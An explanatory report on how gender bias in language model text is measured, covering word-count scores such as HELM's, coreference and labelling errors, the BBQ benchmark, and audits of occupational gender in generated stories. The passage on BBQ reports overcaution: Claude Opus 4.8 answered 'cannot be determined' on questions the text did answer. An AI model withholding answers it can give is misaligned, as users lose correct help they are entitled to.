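*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports a model's continuations of a sentence about "the nurse and his partner" at the altar. In nine continuations, the nurse is a woman. One explains that the man had been in hospital with appendicitis and "she'd been his nurse". The full sentence has three male words and one female one, so "nurse" scores 0.25 towards men. The count therefore links nurses with men, even though the model associated nurses with women strongly enough to override the opening.

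The usual fix is coreference resolution, in which a program works out which words refer to the same person. The audit then counts only the pronouns that refer to the worker. But these programs can be gender-biased themselves. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested three of them on sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. In one example, Stanford's rule-based program linked "the surgeon" to a male or neutral pronoun but not to a female one. An audit that relied on this program would undercount female surgeons.

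Newer programs make fewer mistakes overall. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) used one called FastCoref on model-written stories about talking animals and checked its output against 200 stories labelled by hand. FastCoref reached a mean F1 score of 0.95, where 1 would mean it found every case and made no false assignments. But the animals in these stories have no occupations, so the test doesn't show whether FastCoref is equally accurate for surgeons and nurses.

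### First-person stories and names

Word counts can miss the gender of a first-person narrator, because "I" is on neither the male nor the female word list. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) used pronouns to identify the protagonist's gender in 9,796 short stories, generated for the study with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It found 3,619 male and 2,078 female protagonists. The protagonist's gender was unresolved in the other 4,099 stories, or 42 per cent, mostly because the narrator was "I" or "we".

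A word count may include first-person stories. If such a story contains "he" or "she", the word refers to someone other than the narrator, so the count links the narrator's occupation to the gender of, for example, a brother, boss or spouse.

First-person stories can also distort comparisons between models. In Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3, 15.9 per cent of the narratives were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, even though the prompts had stated the person's gender. The researchers gave the base model a first-person description to continue, and asked the post-trained versions to write a narrative about someone. If most of the first-person narratives came from the base model, a pronoun count would miss far more of its output than of the others'.

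*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) first sorts stories by the pronouns used for the protagonist. It classes a story as first person if words such as "I" make up more than half of those pronouns. It treats a third-person protagonist as male or female only if all of that character's pronouns are of that gender, and it also has a category called "Other".

The counts also miss gender indicated by first names. HELM's gendered word lists don't include them, so "Maria became a mathematician" adds nothing to the female or male total. This matters little in a long story, where pronouns usually follow, but in a staff list or photo caption the name may be the only sign of gender.

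### Negated and quoted stereotypes

"A nurse does not have to be a woman" adds one female word to the count for "nurse", just as "The nurse is a woman" does. A narrower context window would not help, because the negation and the gendered word are in the same short sentence.

Statements about equality can also lower a score without changing any character. Suppose a story uses "he" three times for an engineer and has no other gendered words, so "engineer" scores 0.5. If the model adds "An engineer can be a man or a woman", there are four male words and one female word, and the score falls to 0.30. An audit of models that often add such statements should therefore remove them or report them separately.

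### When writers mention gender

People tend to mention what is unusual, which linguists call marking. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) starts from an experiment in which speakers never mentioned the colour of a lone yellow banana but almost always mentioned that of a blue one. If gender works the same way, writers will say "male nurse" and "female engineer" but just "nurse" for a woman and "engineer" for a man.

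Mentioning gender only when it is unexpected could reverse a result. Suppose a model writes ten one-line texts about nurses, without pronouns. Eight are about women and say "the nurse", and two are about men and say "the male nurse". The count is two male words and no female ones, so "nurse" gets the maximum score towards men.

Ju and colleagues looked for the pattern in 119 billion words of Reddit comments and 3 billion words of Wikipedia, using 37 occupation words. On Reddit, the more women a job had, the more often writers put "male" in front of it (a correlation of about 0.45), as the theory predicts. But they also used "female" more often (0.50), although the theory predicts that it should become redundant. How far a job's gender balance was from even, in either direction, had almost no correlation with how often writers mentioned gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 in Wikipedia). Ju and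 colleagues suggest that people think of gender more readily when a job is associated with women.

An explicit gender word is therefore not a reliable sign of an exception. The link with female-dominated jobs was also very small in Wikipedia, and weaker still in a version of Wikipedia rewritten by Llama 2. Since most gendered words are pronouns, marking probably matters little in long generated texts, but it is a more serious concern in short ones.

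Writers may also treat men as the default and mention gender mainly for women. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) reports 243 feminine and 185 masculine words in MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants. The paper argues that a surplus of feminine words can reflect a male norm, because "person" already suggests a man. This is plausible, but a second word list gave the opposite result on the same data, with 209 feminine and 256 masculine words. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper also points out that people often use "guy" and "actor" for any gender, so a list that treats them as male will overcount men.

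### "They" and people outside both lists

HELM's male and female word lists contain neither "they" nor "non-binary", so their results are not evidence about people of other genders. A model that never writes about a non-binary person can get a perfect score of 0 if its male and female words are balanced. Dev and colleagues argue that measures of erasure should check whether small groups are covered at all, rather than follow the numerical majority. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) adds that occupational biases measured for men and women do not apply meaningfully to every gender.

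HELM's formula allows a third group, but the score then depends heavily on the reference chosen. Ju and colleagues cite estimates that up to about 1 per cent of the US population is non-binary. If the reference is 49.5 per cent male, 49.5 per cent female and 1 per cent non-binary, a model that mentions men and women equally often but never mentions non-binary people gets a bias score of only 0.01. If the reference is a third for each group, the same model scores 0.33. Complete absence looks trivial under the first reference, while any share below a third counts as a shortage under the second. A separate count of non-binary characters would be easier to interpret than either score.

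Counting "they" doesn't show how many characters are non-binary, because the word has several uses. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes "they" for a group, for nobody in particular ("any expert worth their salt") and for one specific person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Only the last can identify someone as non-binary, but writers also use it when they don't know a person's gender. Hartmann deliberately doesn't separate these two cases, so even sorting every pronoun correctly into the three categories would not identify the non-binary characters.

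Sorting uses into the three types is hard. Hartmann had 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models classify 174 uses from Reddit, with the three types about equally common. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the annotators with a language background was right 86.2 per cent of the time, and a group of annotators selected for good performance averaged 78.5 per cent. One person scored 95.7 per cent, higher than any model, but on only a subset of the examples.

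Most uses in ordinary text are plural, which are easier to classify, and Hartmann projects an accuracy of 98.6 per cent for the best model. Rare uses remain a problem even at that accuracy. If only 20 of 1,000 uses refer to a specific person, the model would still make about 14 errors across the 1,000.

Counting only male and female words also misses how often a model avoids gender altogether. In the 23,800 animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected from six models, 57.2 per cent of the animals were called "it" or had no pronoun, and only two stories used "they" for a single animal. If a researcher kept only the gendered animals and computed HELM's distance from one label per story, Mistral Medium 3.1 would look slightly more skewed than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.49 against 0.47. But Mistral Medium 3.1 made the animal male in 27.9 per cent of its stories, compared with 65.2 per cent for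 GPT-5.1. Reporting the share of ungendered animals next to the score would prevent this confusion.

### Bodies and clothes

A writer can avoid every listed word and still suggest a gender. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 phrases about people's appearance from language models, human volunteers and novels. They asked 304 participants in the United States how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person as having each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, so they could not compare genders directly.

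Participants associated 53 per cent of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others, whereas chance alone would account for only about 5 per cent. On average, they associated the phrases most strongly with women and least strongly with non-binary people, and they agreed least about the ratings for non-binary people.

These are differences of degree, so a reader who finds a phrase more typical of women will not necessarily picture a woman, especially when other details suggest a man. Wan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. Researchers could use such a model to check whether supposedly neutral stories lean towards one gender on average, but it is too imprecise to assign a gender to each character. The study covers physical features, though clothes such as a skirt or a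 tie presumably also suggest a gender.

### Assigning a gender to the character

A researcher can avoid many of these errors by first deciding the gender of each person described and then counting people instead of words. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | Used by | Tested on | Result | Texts left without a male or female label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the character's name | Chen and colleagues | 3,000 stories labelled by hand | 98.77% correct | Names that are almost equally male and female |
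| Compare pronouns and honorifics | Mickel and colleagues | Texts whose prompts stated the gender | 99.7% to 99.9% correct | 2% to 20%, depending on the model, when the prompt states no gender |
| Ask a language model | Gadhia and colleagues | 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated the gender | 90.5% match | 4.0%, labelled "none" |
| Resolve the pronouns | Finkley and colleagues | 200 animal stories labelled by hand | Mean F1 of 0.95 | Animals with neutral pronouns or none, reported separately |

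Chen and colleagues inferred gender from names because their stories often had several characters or a first-person narrator. Their prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a software package estimated how male or female each name was. They discarded only names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a name slightly more common among women than men counts as entirely female. Accuracy also depends on where a story is set (Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in the United States), and the method cannot identify a non-binary character. Even so, about 37 errors in 3,000 stories is a low rate for a method that uses only the name.

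In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) label a text male or female according to whether it contains more male words, such as "he" and "Mr", or more female words, such as "she" and "Ms". They label a text non-binary only if it contains a term such as "non-binary" and uses "they" and "their" more often than the male and female words combined. The program discards ties and texts with no gendered words.

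The accuracy of over 99.6 per cent was measured on biographies and personas whose prompts specified a woman, a man or a non-binary person. These are easy cases, since the prompt gave the model a gender to express and the text usually had one main character. When the prompt gave no gender, the method labelled 98.2 per cent of the texts from Llama 3.1, 94.3 per cent from GPT-4o-mini and 80.5 per cent from GPT-3.5. If 70 per cent of the labelled GPT-3.5 texts were about women and the rest about men, women would make up 56 per cent of all its texts and men 24 per cent, with the remainder unlabelled.

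The rule also does not count singular "they". Suppose a biography calls a mathematician "they" 20 times, never uses the term "non-binary", and refers once to a mentor as "her". The program finds one female word and no male words, so it labels the mathematician female.

Gadhia and colleagues used Flan-T5, a Google language model, to label each narrative as male, female or neither from cues such as names, titles and pronouns. The label contradicted the prompt in 5.5 per cent of cases, though in some of these OLMo 3 may have written the wrong gender. More worryingly, Flan-T5 labelled only 4.0 per cent of narratives as "none", although 15.9 per cent were in the first person without gendered pronouns. It must have assigned a gender to at least three quarters of those first-person narratives. Names or phrases such as "as a woman" may have justified many of these labels. But if Flan-T5 inferred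 gender from the occupation, the audit would partly measure Flan-T5's stereotypes.

### Which errors cancel out

Counting more text makes the effect of an error more consistent but does not necessarily reduce it. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's engineers are men, so the correct score is 0.40. If 40 per cent of the gendered words describe other people, split evenly between men and women, the male share of the words is 74 per cent and the score is 0.24. Adding ten thousand stories with the same proportions would still give 0.24.

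Errors that are equally likely in both directions cancel only when the true shares of men and women are equal. Otherwise they pull the score towards 0 and make the model look less biased than it is. For example, if 90 per cent of the people are men and a program mislabels 6 per cent of each gender, it counts more men as women than women as men, and the measured male share falls to 85.2 per cent.

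Missing texts do not distort the shares if they are missing equally often for each gender. This may be roughly true of first-person stories when the narrator's gender does not affect the choice of "I". Neutral wording is riskier because a model may use it more often for one gender. If a model describes 60 male and 40 female engineers but uses no gendered words for 10 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, the program counts 54 men and 20 women. The measured male share is then 73 per cent instead of 60, and the score is 0.23 instead of 0.10.

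Some errors skew the counts in a predictable direction. When a text mentions gender mainly where it is unexpected, as in "male nurse", a stereotyped job looks more balanced than it is, or even appears to lean the other way. A coreference program or labelling model that relies on stereotypes makes the job look more stereotyped. Counts based on one list of male words and one of female words record zero non-binary people, however many the model describes.

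Researchers can correct for mislabelling if they check a sample by hand and measure how often the program confuses men and women:

corrected male share = (observed male share − rate of women labelled male) / (1 − rate of women labelled male − rate of men labelled female)

In the example, this gives (0.852 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.12), or 0.90, the true share. The error rates have to come from texts like those in the audit. Rates from prompts that state the gender, such as those Mickel and colleagues report, are probably too low for prompts that don't state it.

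## What have developers and benchmarks reported with these counts?

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published gender results for GPT-3, GPT-2, and then 30 models at once. HELM's makers and at least one large developer, Anthropic, have since turned to other tests of bias.

### GPT-3: probabilities for jobs, counts for descriptions

In 2020 OpenAI's developers tested GPT-3 with unfinished sentences such as "The detective was a", one for each of 388 occupations. They compared how likely GPT-3 was to continue each sentence with a male word such as "man" or a female word such as "woman". Male words were more likely for 83 per cent of the occupations. GPT-3 heavily favoured male words for banker, legislator, mason and sheriff, and favoured female words for midwife, nurse and receptionist.

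This test counts no words in generated text. It reads the model's probabilities directly, and the 83 per cent is a share of occupations, not of sentences or people. To measure the size of the lean, the developers averaged a log ratio over all the occupations:

average of log( P(female word) / P(male word) )

The researchers repeated the test with "competent" or "incompetent" in front of the occupation. The last column of the table shows the averages as ratios, assuming the logarithms are natural.

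| Prompt | Average log ratio | Typical ratio, male to female |
|---|---|---|
| "The detective was a" | −1.11 | 3.0 |
| "The competent detective was a" | −2.14 | 8.5 |
| "The incompetent detective was a" | −1.15 | 3.2 |

The third prompt is a useful control because adding "incompetent" barely changed the ratio, so the jump after "competent" did not come merely from adding an adjective. However, the developers reported no base rate from a sentence without an occupation, such as "The person was a". If GPT-3 gave "man" a higher probability than "woman" after almost any subject, part of the 83 per cent reflects that general tendency and not associations with particular jobs.

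The second test counted words in generated text, but it concerned descriptions rather than occupations. The developers generated 800 texts of length 50 for each prompt, using prompts such as "He was very", "She was very" and "She would be described as". They looked for the adjectives and adverbs most skewed towards one gender. The table gives the ten words they listed for each gender in alphabetical order, with each word's count.

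| Prompts about | Most skewed words | Average count for all words |
|---|---|---|
| Men | eccentric (13), fantastic (13), jolly (10), large (16), lazy (14), mostly (15), personable (22), protect (10), stable (9), survive (7) | 17.5 |
| Women | beautiful (158), bubbly (12), easy-going (12), gorgeous (28), naughty (12), optimistic (12), petite (10), pregnant (10), sucked (8), tight (10) | 23.9 |

The developers concluded that GPT-3 described women by their appearance more often than it did men, and used a wider range of adjectives for men. The 158 uses of "beautiful" are good evidence for the first conclusion. Most of the other words are weak evidence, because 17 of the 20 occurred less often than the average word for their gender. Ranking words by how skewed they are favours rare ones, whose counts can be lopsided by chance. The list also includes "protect", "survive" and "sucked", which are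 verbs, so the program that labelled parts of speech evidently mislabelled some words. The developers gave each word's count for only one gender, so readers cannot calculate how skewed it was.

Neither test could show whether GPT-3 mentioned men more often than women in its own writing, because the first forced it to choose a gender and the second gave it one.

### GPT-2: which jobs go to women and men

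The following year, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) also specified the gender in the prompt, but had GPT-2 generate the job. For *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, they collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a". They used the smallest version of GPT-2 because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Some prompts added a religion, ethnicity, sexuality or political affiliation, and others used a first name. A program extracted the job titles from the completions. The basic comparison used 7,000 completions each for "man" and "woman".

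Half of the answers for women named one of eight jobs, and 90 per cent named one of 43. For men, the figures were 16 and 66. More than 90 per cent of the software engineers were men, and more than 90 per cent of the prostitutes were women. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were roughly balanced between men and women.

Kirk and colleagues then compared GPT-2's output for 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs with American labour statistics for 2019. They first rescaled the output to the real make-up of the workforce, because their prompts had described as many women as men. Ranking the jobs by their share of women gave a similar order in GPT-2's output and in the statistics (a Kendall correlation of 0.628, where 1 means the same order). The jobs were somewhat less segregated in GPT-2's output than in reality. Its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where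 women held less than a quarter of the posts, and 6.5 points too low where they held more than three quarters.

They describe this as pulling the distribution towards parity, and suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, than about typical cases. The shifts could also arise if the model sometimes ignored the gender in the prompt. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's mentions of any job follow the workforce, and the other 20 per cent are split evenly between men and women for this reason. A job with 10 per cent women would then come out at 18 per cent, and one with 90 per cent at 82 per cent, which are shifts of about the size they found.

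The result on variety points the other way. GPT-2's five most frequent jobs for women (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41 per cent of its answers, while the top five in the labour data employed 17 per cent of working women. For men the figures were 24 and 14 per cent. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 10 per cent, but the shares in its table add up to 14.)

Both findings can be true because one concerns the share of nurses who are women and the other the share of women who are nurses. In GPT-2's text, 11 per cent of women were nurses, against about 4 per cent in the American workforce. If 2 per cent of the men in its text were also nurses, and there were equal numbers of men and women, 85 per cent of the nurses would be women. That is slightly below the real share, even though a woman in the text was nearly three times as likely to be a nurse as a woman in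 the workforce. HELM's association score covers only the first kind of share, so a model could do well on it and still show women in a much narrower range of work.

### HELM: more accurate models scored worse

Liang and colleagues applied word counts far more widely in their 2022 benchmark, HELM, which covered 30 models and 16 core tasks. They calculated four bias scores for each suitable task, one each for gender representation, racial representation, gender associations and racial associations. They used only the gender representation score when comparing bias with other qualities such as accuracy, so that score is HELM's main measure of bias.

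More accurate models tended to have higher scores, meaning more bias. Bias was more strongly correlated with what HELM calls fairness. To measure fairness, the researchers rewrote test questions in African American English or changed the race or gender of the people in them, then recorded each model's worst accuracy across the versions. The correlation between fairness and gender bias averaged more than 0.5 across tasks, so models that were more accurate despite these changes tended to write less balanced text. Liang and colleagues call this a clear and surprising trade-off.

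Fairness measured this way is a form of accuracy, and the two were extremely strongly correlated in HELM's results. The trade-off with fairness is therefore largely the same finding as the trade-off with accuracy.

They also compared the models in pairs, recording which had the higher score on each task. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model from the BigScience project, was the most toxic of the 30 but one of the three least gender-biased. The original GPT-3 was one of the four most biased but among the less toxic. Liang and colleagues conclude that measuring one of these harms may not be enough, and that reducing one could affect the other. The first conclusion is sound, but testing the second requires an experiment that changes a single model, because T0++ and GPT-3 differ in many other ways. Pairwise comparisons also ignore the size of a difference. Toxic text was rare, with every model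 producing it less than 1 per cent of the time on three of the question-answering tasks.

### How much of the score comes from the task

A representation score describes the people in a text, but in most of HELM's tasks the model has little influence over who those people are. The table groups the 16 tasks by what the model has to produce.

| Tasks | What the model produces | Gender bias score? | Fairness score? |
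|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | A choice among given answers | no | yes |
| BoolQ, MS MARCO (two versions), IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT | A label, such as "yes" or "positive" | yes | yes |
| NaturalQuestions (two versions), NarrativeQA, QuAC | A short answer to a question | yes | yes |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | A summary of a news article | yes | no |

None of the 16 tasks involves writing a story or any other text in which the model invents characters. The correlation between fairness and gender bias can come only from the ten tasks that have both scores. Six of those require a label and four require a short answer. The two summarisation tasks produced the longest texts but had no fairness score, so they did not contribute to the correlation.

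A correct label such as "yes" contains no gendered words, so any bias score on these tasks must come from extra text that the task did not call for. Chance could then create a link between bias scores and accuracy. A model that follows the format closely writes few extra words, so chance inflates its score more than that of a less accurate model that writes more of them. Liang and colleagues released all the generated text, so anyone can check how many gendered words each score is based on.

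HELM's scores for race can be extreme when relevant words are rare. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, all but three models had a racial representation score of 0.667, the worst possible score with three groups. A model gets this score when every listed surname it uses belongs to the same group, even if it uses only one. Liang and colleagues expect the effect to be weak because the models rarely used words from the surname lists.

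Short answers raise another problem, because the correct ones may already be skewed. Suppose a set of questions about novels has correct answers such as "his father" and "her brother's ship", and 70 per cent of the gendered words in them are male. A model that gets every answer right scores 0.20. Another model gets half of them right, and its wrong answers contain equal numbers of male and female words. If its right and wrong answers contain the same number of gendered words, 60 per cent of its gendered words are male and it scores 0.10. The second model looks half as biased because it answers fewer questions correctly. This could also explain part of HELM's trade-off, though nobody has shown how much.

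The people mentioned in a summary come from the article. If 70 per cent of the gendered words in a set of articles are male, summaries that keep the same proportions score 0.20 whichever model writes them. Consistent with this, all the models in HELM had very similar association scores on the news summaries, especially on CNN/DailyMail. Liang and colleagues suggest that future measures control for bias in the source documents. A simple way to do this could be to subtract the male share in the articles from the male share in the summaries. If a model's summaries of the same articles were 75 per cent male, the subtraction would show that the model had added five percentage points to the male share, which cannot be seen from its score of 0.25 alone.

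The models differed more on representation, but not consistently across tasks. YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, had the highest gender bias of any model on CNN/DailyMail and one of the lowest on XSUM, though both tasks ask for summaries of news. Because its ranking changed so much between two similar tasks, neither result is a good guide to how it would write about women and men elsewhere.

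### What replaced the counts

HELM's developers soon dropped the counts from their main leaderboards. The first successor, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), came a year later and tested only capabilities. It omits several older measures, partly because fairness and robustness closely followed accuracy and because many newer models did not provide the probabilities that some measures need. It gives no specific reason for dropping the bias counts, beyond leaving safety to a separate benchmark. The counts would have had little text to measure in any case, since the new tasks again called mostly for short answers.

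In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues published the separate benchmark, *HELM Safety*. They tested 24 models on five sets of questions and prompts, and chose BBQ to represent discrimination. Two of them, Bommasani and Liang, had also written the 2022 paper on measuring bias by counting words.

BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) consists of short scenes about two people, each followed by a multiple-choice question. An invented example is "A man and a woman applied for the engineering job. Who was bad at maths?" The answers are the man, the woman, and "I don't know". The right answer is "I don't know", because the scene gives no evidence either way. A second version adds a sentence that provides the evidence, for instance that the man had failed the maths test. If a model still picks the woman, its answer follows the stereotype rather than the text.

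Developers have also used BBQ in system cards, the reports on testing that they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic divided its bias evaluations into political even-handedness and BBQ. In a card from mid-2026, it added election integrity and grouped the three under "bias and integrity". Neither card's table of contents lists a measure of how often the model writes about women and men.

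A claim that a new model has "low bias" may refer to political bias rather than gender bias. Anthropic's automated test of political even-handedness, for example, rates how well a chatbot presents and engages with opposing views, and how often it refuses to answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), two Claude models scored 95 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 and GPT-5 scored 89. OpenAI had reported a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models.

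### What the change gains and loses

BBQ avoids several of the problems with counting. Each question has a correct answer, so nobody has to decide whether engineers in a text should be half women or match the workforce. The test needs no gendered word list, and long answers do not count more than short ones. Its bias score is positive when the model's answers tend to follow social prejudice and negative when they tend to go against it, whereas HELM's word-count scores do not distinguish the two.

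However, HELM Safety's main BBQ measure is accuracy, which does not distinguish a model that relies on stereotypes from one that is overcautious. A model that wrongly picks the stereotyped person in ten of 100 questions and gets the rest right scores 90 per cent. A model gets the same score if its only mistakes are answering "I don't know" to ten questions when the text gives the answer.

Overcaution is a problem in recent models. On questions that the text does answer, the accuracy of Anthropic's models fell over three recent versions from 88 to 81 per cent, and then to 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's bias scores stayed close to zero because almost all of its mistakes on these questions were answering "cannot be determined". In its system card summary, Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is generally as good as or better than its predecessor on several groups of tests, including bias and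 integrity. That may be a fair summary of the whole group, but readers need both the accuracy and the bias score to notice the decline.

BBQ has also become too easy for the best models, so it no longer separates them. In HELM's 2022 results, one OpenAI model answered 89.5 per cent of the questions correctly, the next best answered 48.4 per cent, and 27 of the 30 models scored 40 per cent or below, not far above the third expected from guessing. By 2024 Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs that the top scores on their safety tests were approaching the maximum. A later version of the leaderboard covered 81 models, and AIMS's *BBQ*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks the test as saturated.

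The more serious loss is that BBQ cannot detect whether a model leaves women out of its own writing, which the counts were meant to measure. Each BBQ scene already contains the people its question is about. The test checks, for example, whether a model declines to guess who is bad at maths, which is a different task from choosing a character for a story. BBQ also covers many groups that American anti-discrimination law protects, including religious ones, so readers may learn little about gender from a single overall score, and even less about gender and work.

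HELM will not fill this gap because it is in maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the existing leaderboards online but add no new evaluations to them. The software still includes bias metrics, according to Stanford CRFM's overview page for the project, so anyone can run the counts on a new model. Researchers continue to count gendered words or characters in separate audits, such as the two studies of the OLMo models. But each audit uses its own prompts, occupations and rules for assigning gender, so their figures do not form a series that would show whether models have changed since 2022.

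## Which gender do newer models give a worker when the prompt names none?

Most of HELM's tasks already included people, in a question or a news article, so the counts showed little about the gender of the people a model invents. Later audits test this directly by naming an occupation in the prompt, leaving out gender, and recording the gender of the person in each of many generated texts. In the largest of these audits, recent models often portray workers in male-dominated professions as women, but still portray carpenters, electricians and truck drivers as men.

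### What the prompts ask for

A prompt that names no gender still has to produce a text that reveals one, and the audits do this differently.

| Audit | Models | Occupations | Texts per model and occupation | What reveals the gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 106 | 75 | The prompt asks for the main character's full name |
| *Generating the Modal Worker* | 4 | 41 | 10,000 (1,000 for DeepSeek) | The prompt asks for a profile with a field for gender |
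| Gadhia and colleagues | 4 stages of OLMo 3 | 15 | 160 | The prompt lists gender among the details to fill in |
| Thaler and colleagues | 3 versions of OLMo 7B | 220 | 4,600 | Only the words the model happens to use |

A model may give a worker a different gender when it fills in a field labelled "gender" than when it picks a name for a story, so gender shares from audits that use different tasks are not interchangeable.

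These audits collect each text separately, so the model cannot see what it wrote before. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, instead requested 24 stories at once and told the model to give each character a gender and an ethnicity. If a model always starts with a woman and then alternates, a single request for 24 stories produces 12 women and 12 men, but 24 people who each request one story all get a woman. Separate requests better reflect what individual users would see. Dimgba and colleagues also got longer texts when they requested a single story, often more than 800 words, compared with one to three sentences per story in a batch.

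### More women, in the same order

Chen and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini, three sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. Each wrote 7,950 stories at its default settings. Women were at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men reached that level in only five. In reality, some of the jobs the models gave mostly to women, such as lawyer, are evenly split or have slightly more men.

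The figure of 35 probably understates each model's skew. Chen and colleagues report that the median male share across occupations was below 20 per cent for every model, so each model must have made at least 80 per cent of the characters women in about 53 occupations, half of the total. The figure of 35 would make sense if it covers only the occupations where all ten models passed the threshold.

They then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared each model's ranking with two others, one from American workforce data and one from the 2003 ratings of how male or female each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them.

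| Model | Agreement with workforce data | Agreement with stereotype ratings | Average male share minus workforce share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.635 | 0.698 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.664 | 0.741 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.613 | 0.692 | −28.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.616 | 0.720 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.594 | 0.671 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.538 | 0.567 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.552 | 0.636 | −22.5 |
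| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.558 | 0.637 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.337 | 0.456 | −17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.538 | 0.636 | −19.5 |

All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched the workforce. The averages are 0.65 and 0.56, so a typical model agreed with the ratings on about 82 per cent of pairs of jobs and with the workforce on about 78 per cent (ignoring ties). This comparison uses only the order of the jobs, which avoids the doubtful step of converting ratings into percentages.

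The advantage of the ratings is small, though, and may not be real. All ten models were compared with the same two reference lists, so a flaw in either list would affect all ten results. One plausible flaw is that the workforce data put writers and authors in one category, so they cannot rank one above the other, while the ratings can. Chen and colleagues tested whether each correlation differs from zero, but not whether the two sets of correlations differ from each other. It is safer to conclude that the models kept a familiar order of occupations, whichever list defines it.

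The number of women can rise without changing that order. The table shows an imaginary model before and after two shifts, each applied equally to every job. The first adds 30 percentage points to the female share. The second multiplies the odds of a woman (the number of women for each man) by four.

| Occupation | Female share before | 30 points added | Odds multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|
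| Carpenter | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| Programmer | 25% | 55% | 57% |
| Doctor | 40% | 70% | 73% |
| Teacher | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| Nurse | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **70%** | **67%** |

Women are the majority in four of the five jobs, up from two, but the jobs rank in the same order by female share (Kendall's tau = 1), with carpenters still the most male and nurses the most female. A change in a model's average female share is therefore not evidence of a change in the order of the jobs, or vice versa.

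### One gender for each job

*Generating the Modal Worker* compares personas generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with American workforce data for 2023. (The paper reports over 1.5 million personas in total, but 10,000 per occupation for three models and 1,000 for the fourth add up to about 1.27 million.) Its main finding on gender is that the models rarely vary it within an occupation. For the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99 per cent of them the same gender, and Gemini 89 per cent.

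Such a model assigns one gender to each occupation, such as chef or engineer, and repeats it, rather than producing a skewed mix of men and women. A thousand more personas would therefore add almost nothing, because the evidence about a model amounts to about 41 choices, one per occupation, rather than 10,000 separate draws for each.

In 137 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the same as in the workforce, and the model usually exaggerated that majority. In the other 27, the model reversed the majority, 20 times from men to women. Women are 23 per cent of American chefs, but between 59 and 100 per cent of the chefs in the four models' personas. Three of the four models also made most chemists and doctors women. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85 per cent of software developers women, against 20 per cent in the workforce, and 78 per cent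 of engineers, against 15 per cent.

The models overstated men most in manual jobs, including truck driver, construction worker and electrician. Men already dominate these jobs, so the models can overstate their share by only a few percentage points, but that can be enough to remove most or all of the women. Overall, the models gave traditionally female jobs and a good deal of professional work to women, and manual work to men.

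The paper's figures for the overall shift conflict. On average across occupations, women were modestly more common in the models' output than in the workforce. But a regression that pools the four models puts their female share 6.1 points below the workforce share at the median occupation, where women hold about 36 per cent of jobs. Separate regressions for each model put the female share above the workforce share for GPT-4 (by 10.7 points), DeepSeek (9.1) and Mistral (6.9), and below it only for Gemini (7.6). The pooled estimate is close to Gemini's, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the other three models.

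Gemini's estimate also looks odd, given how often the model reversed a male majority. This is probably because this type of regression gives less weight to unusual occupations, and a job that goes from 20 to 85 per cent female is very unusual. The number of reversals is easier to interpret than either estimate.

### Results for newer models

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) was published in November but tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Women were the protagonists of 172 of its 360 narratives (48 per cent), which covered nine professions in four countries. The paper calls this a modest male skew, but the margin of error for 360 texts is about five percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

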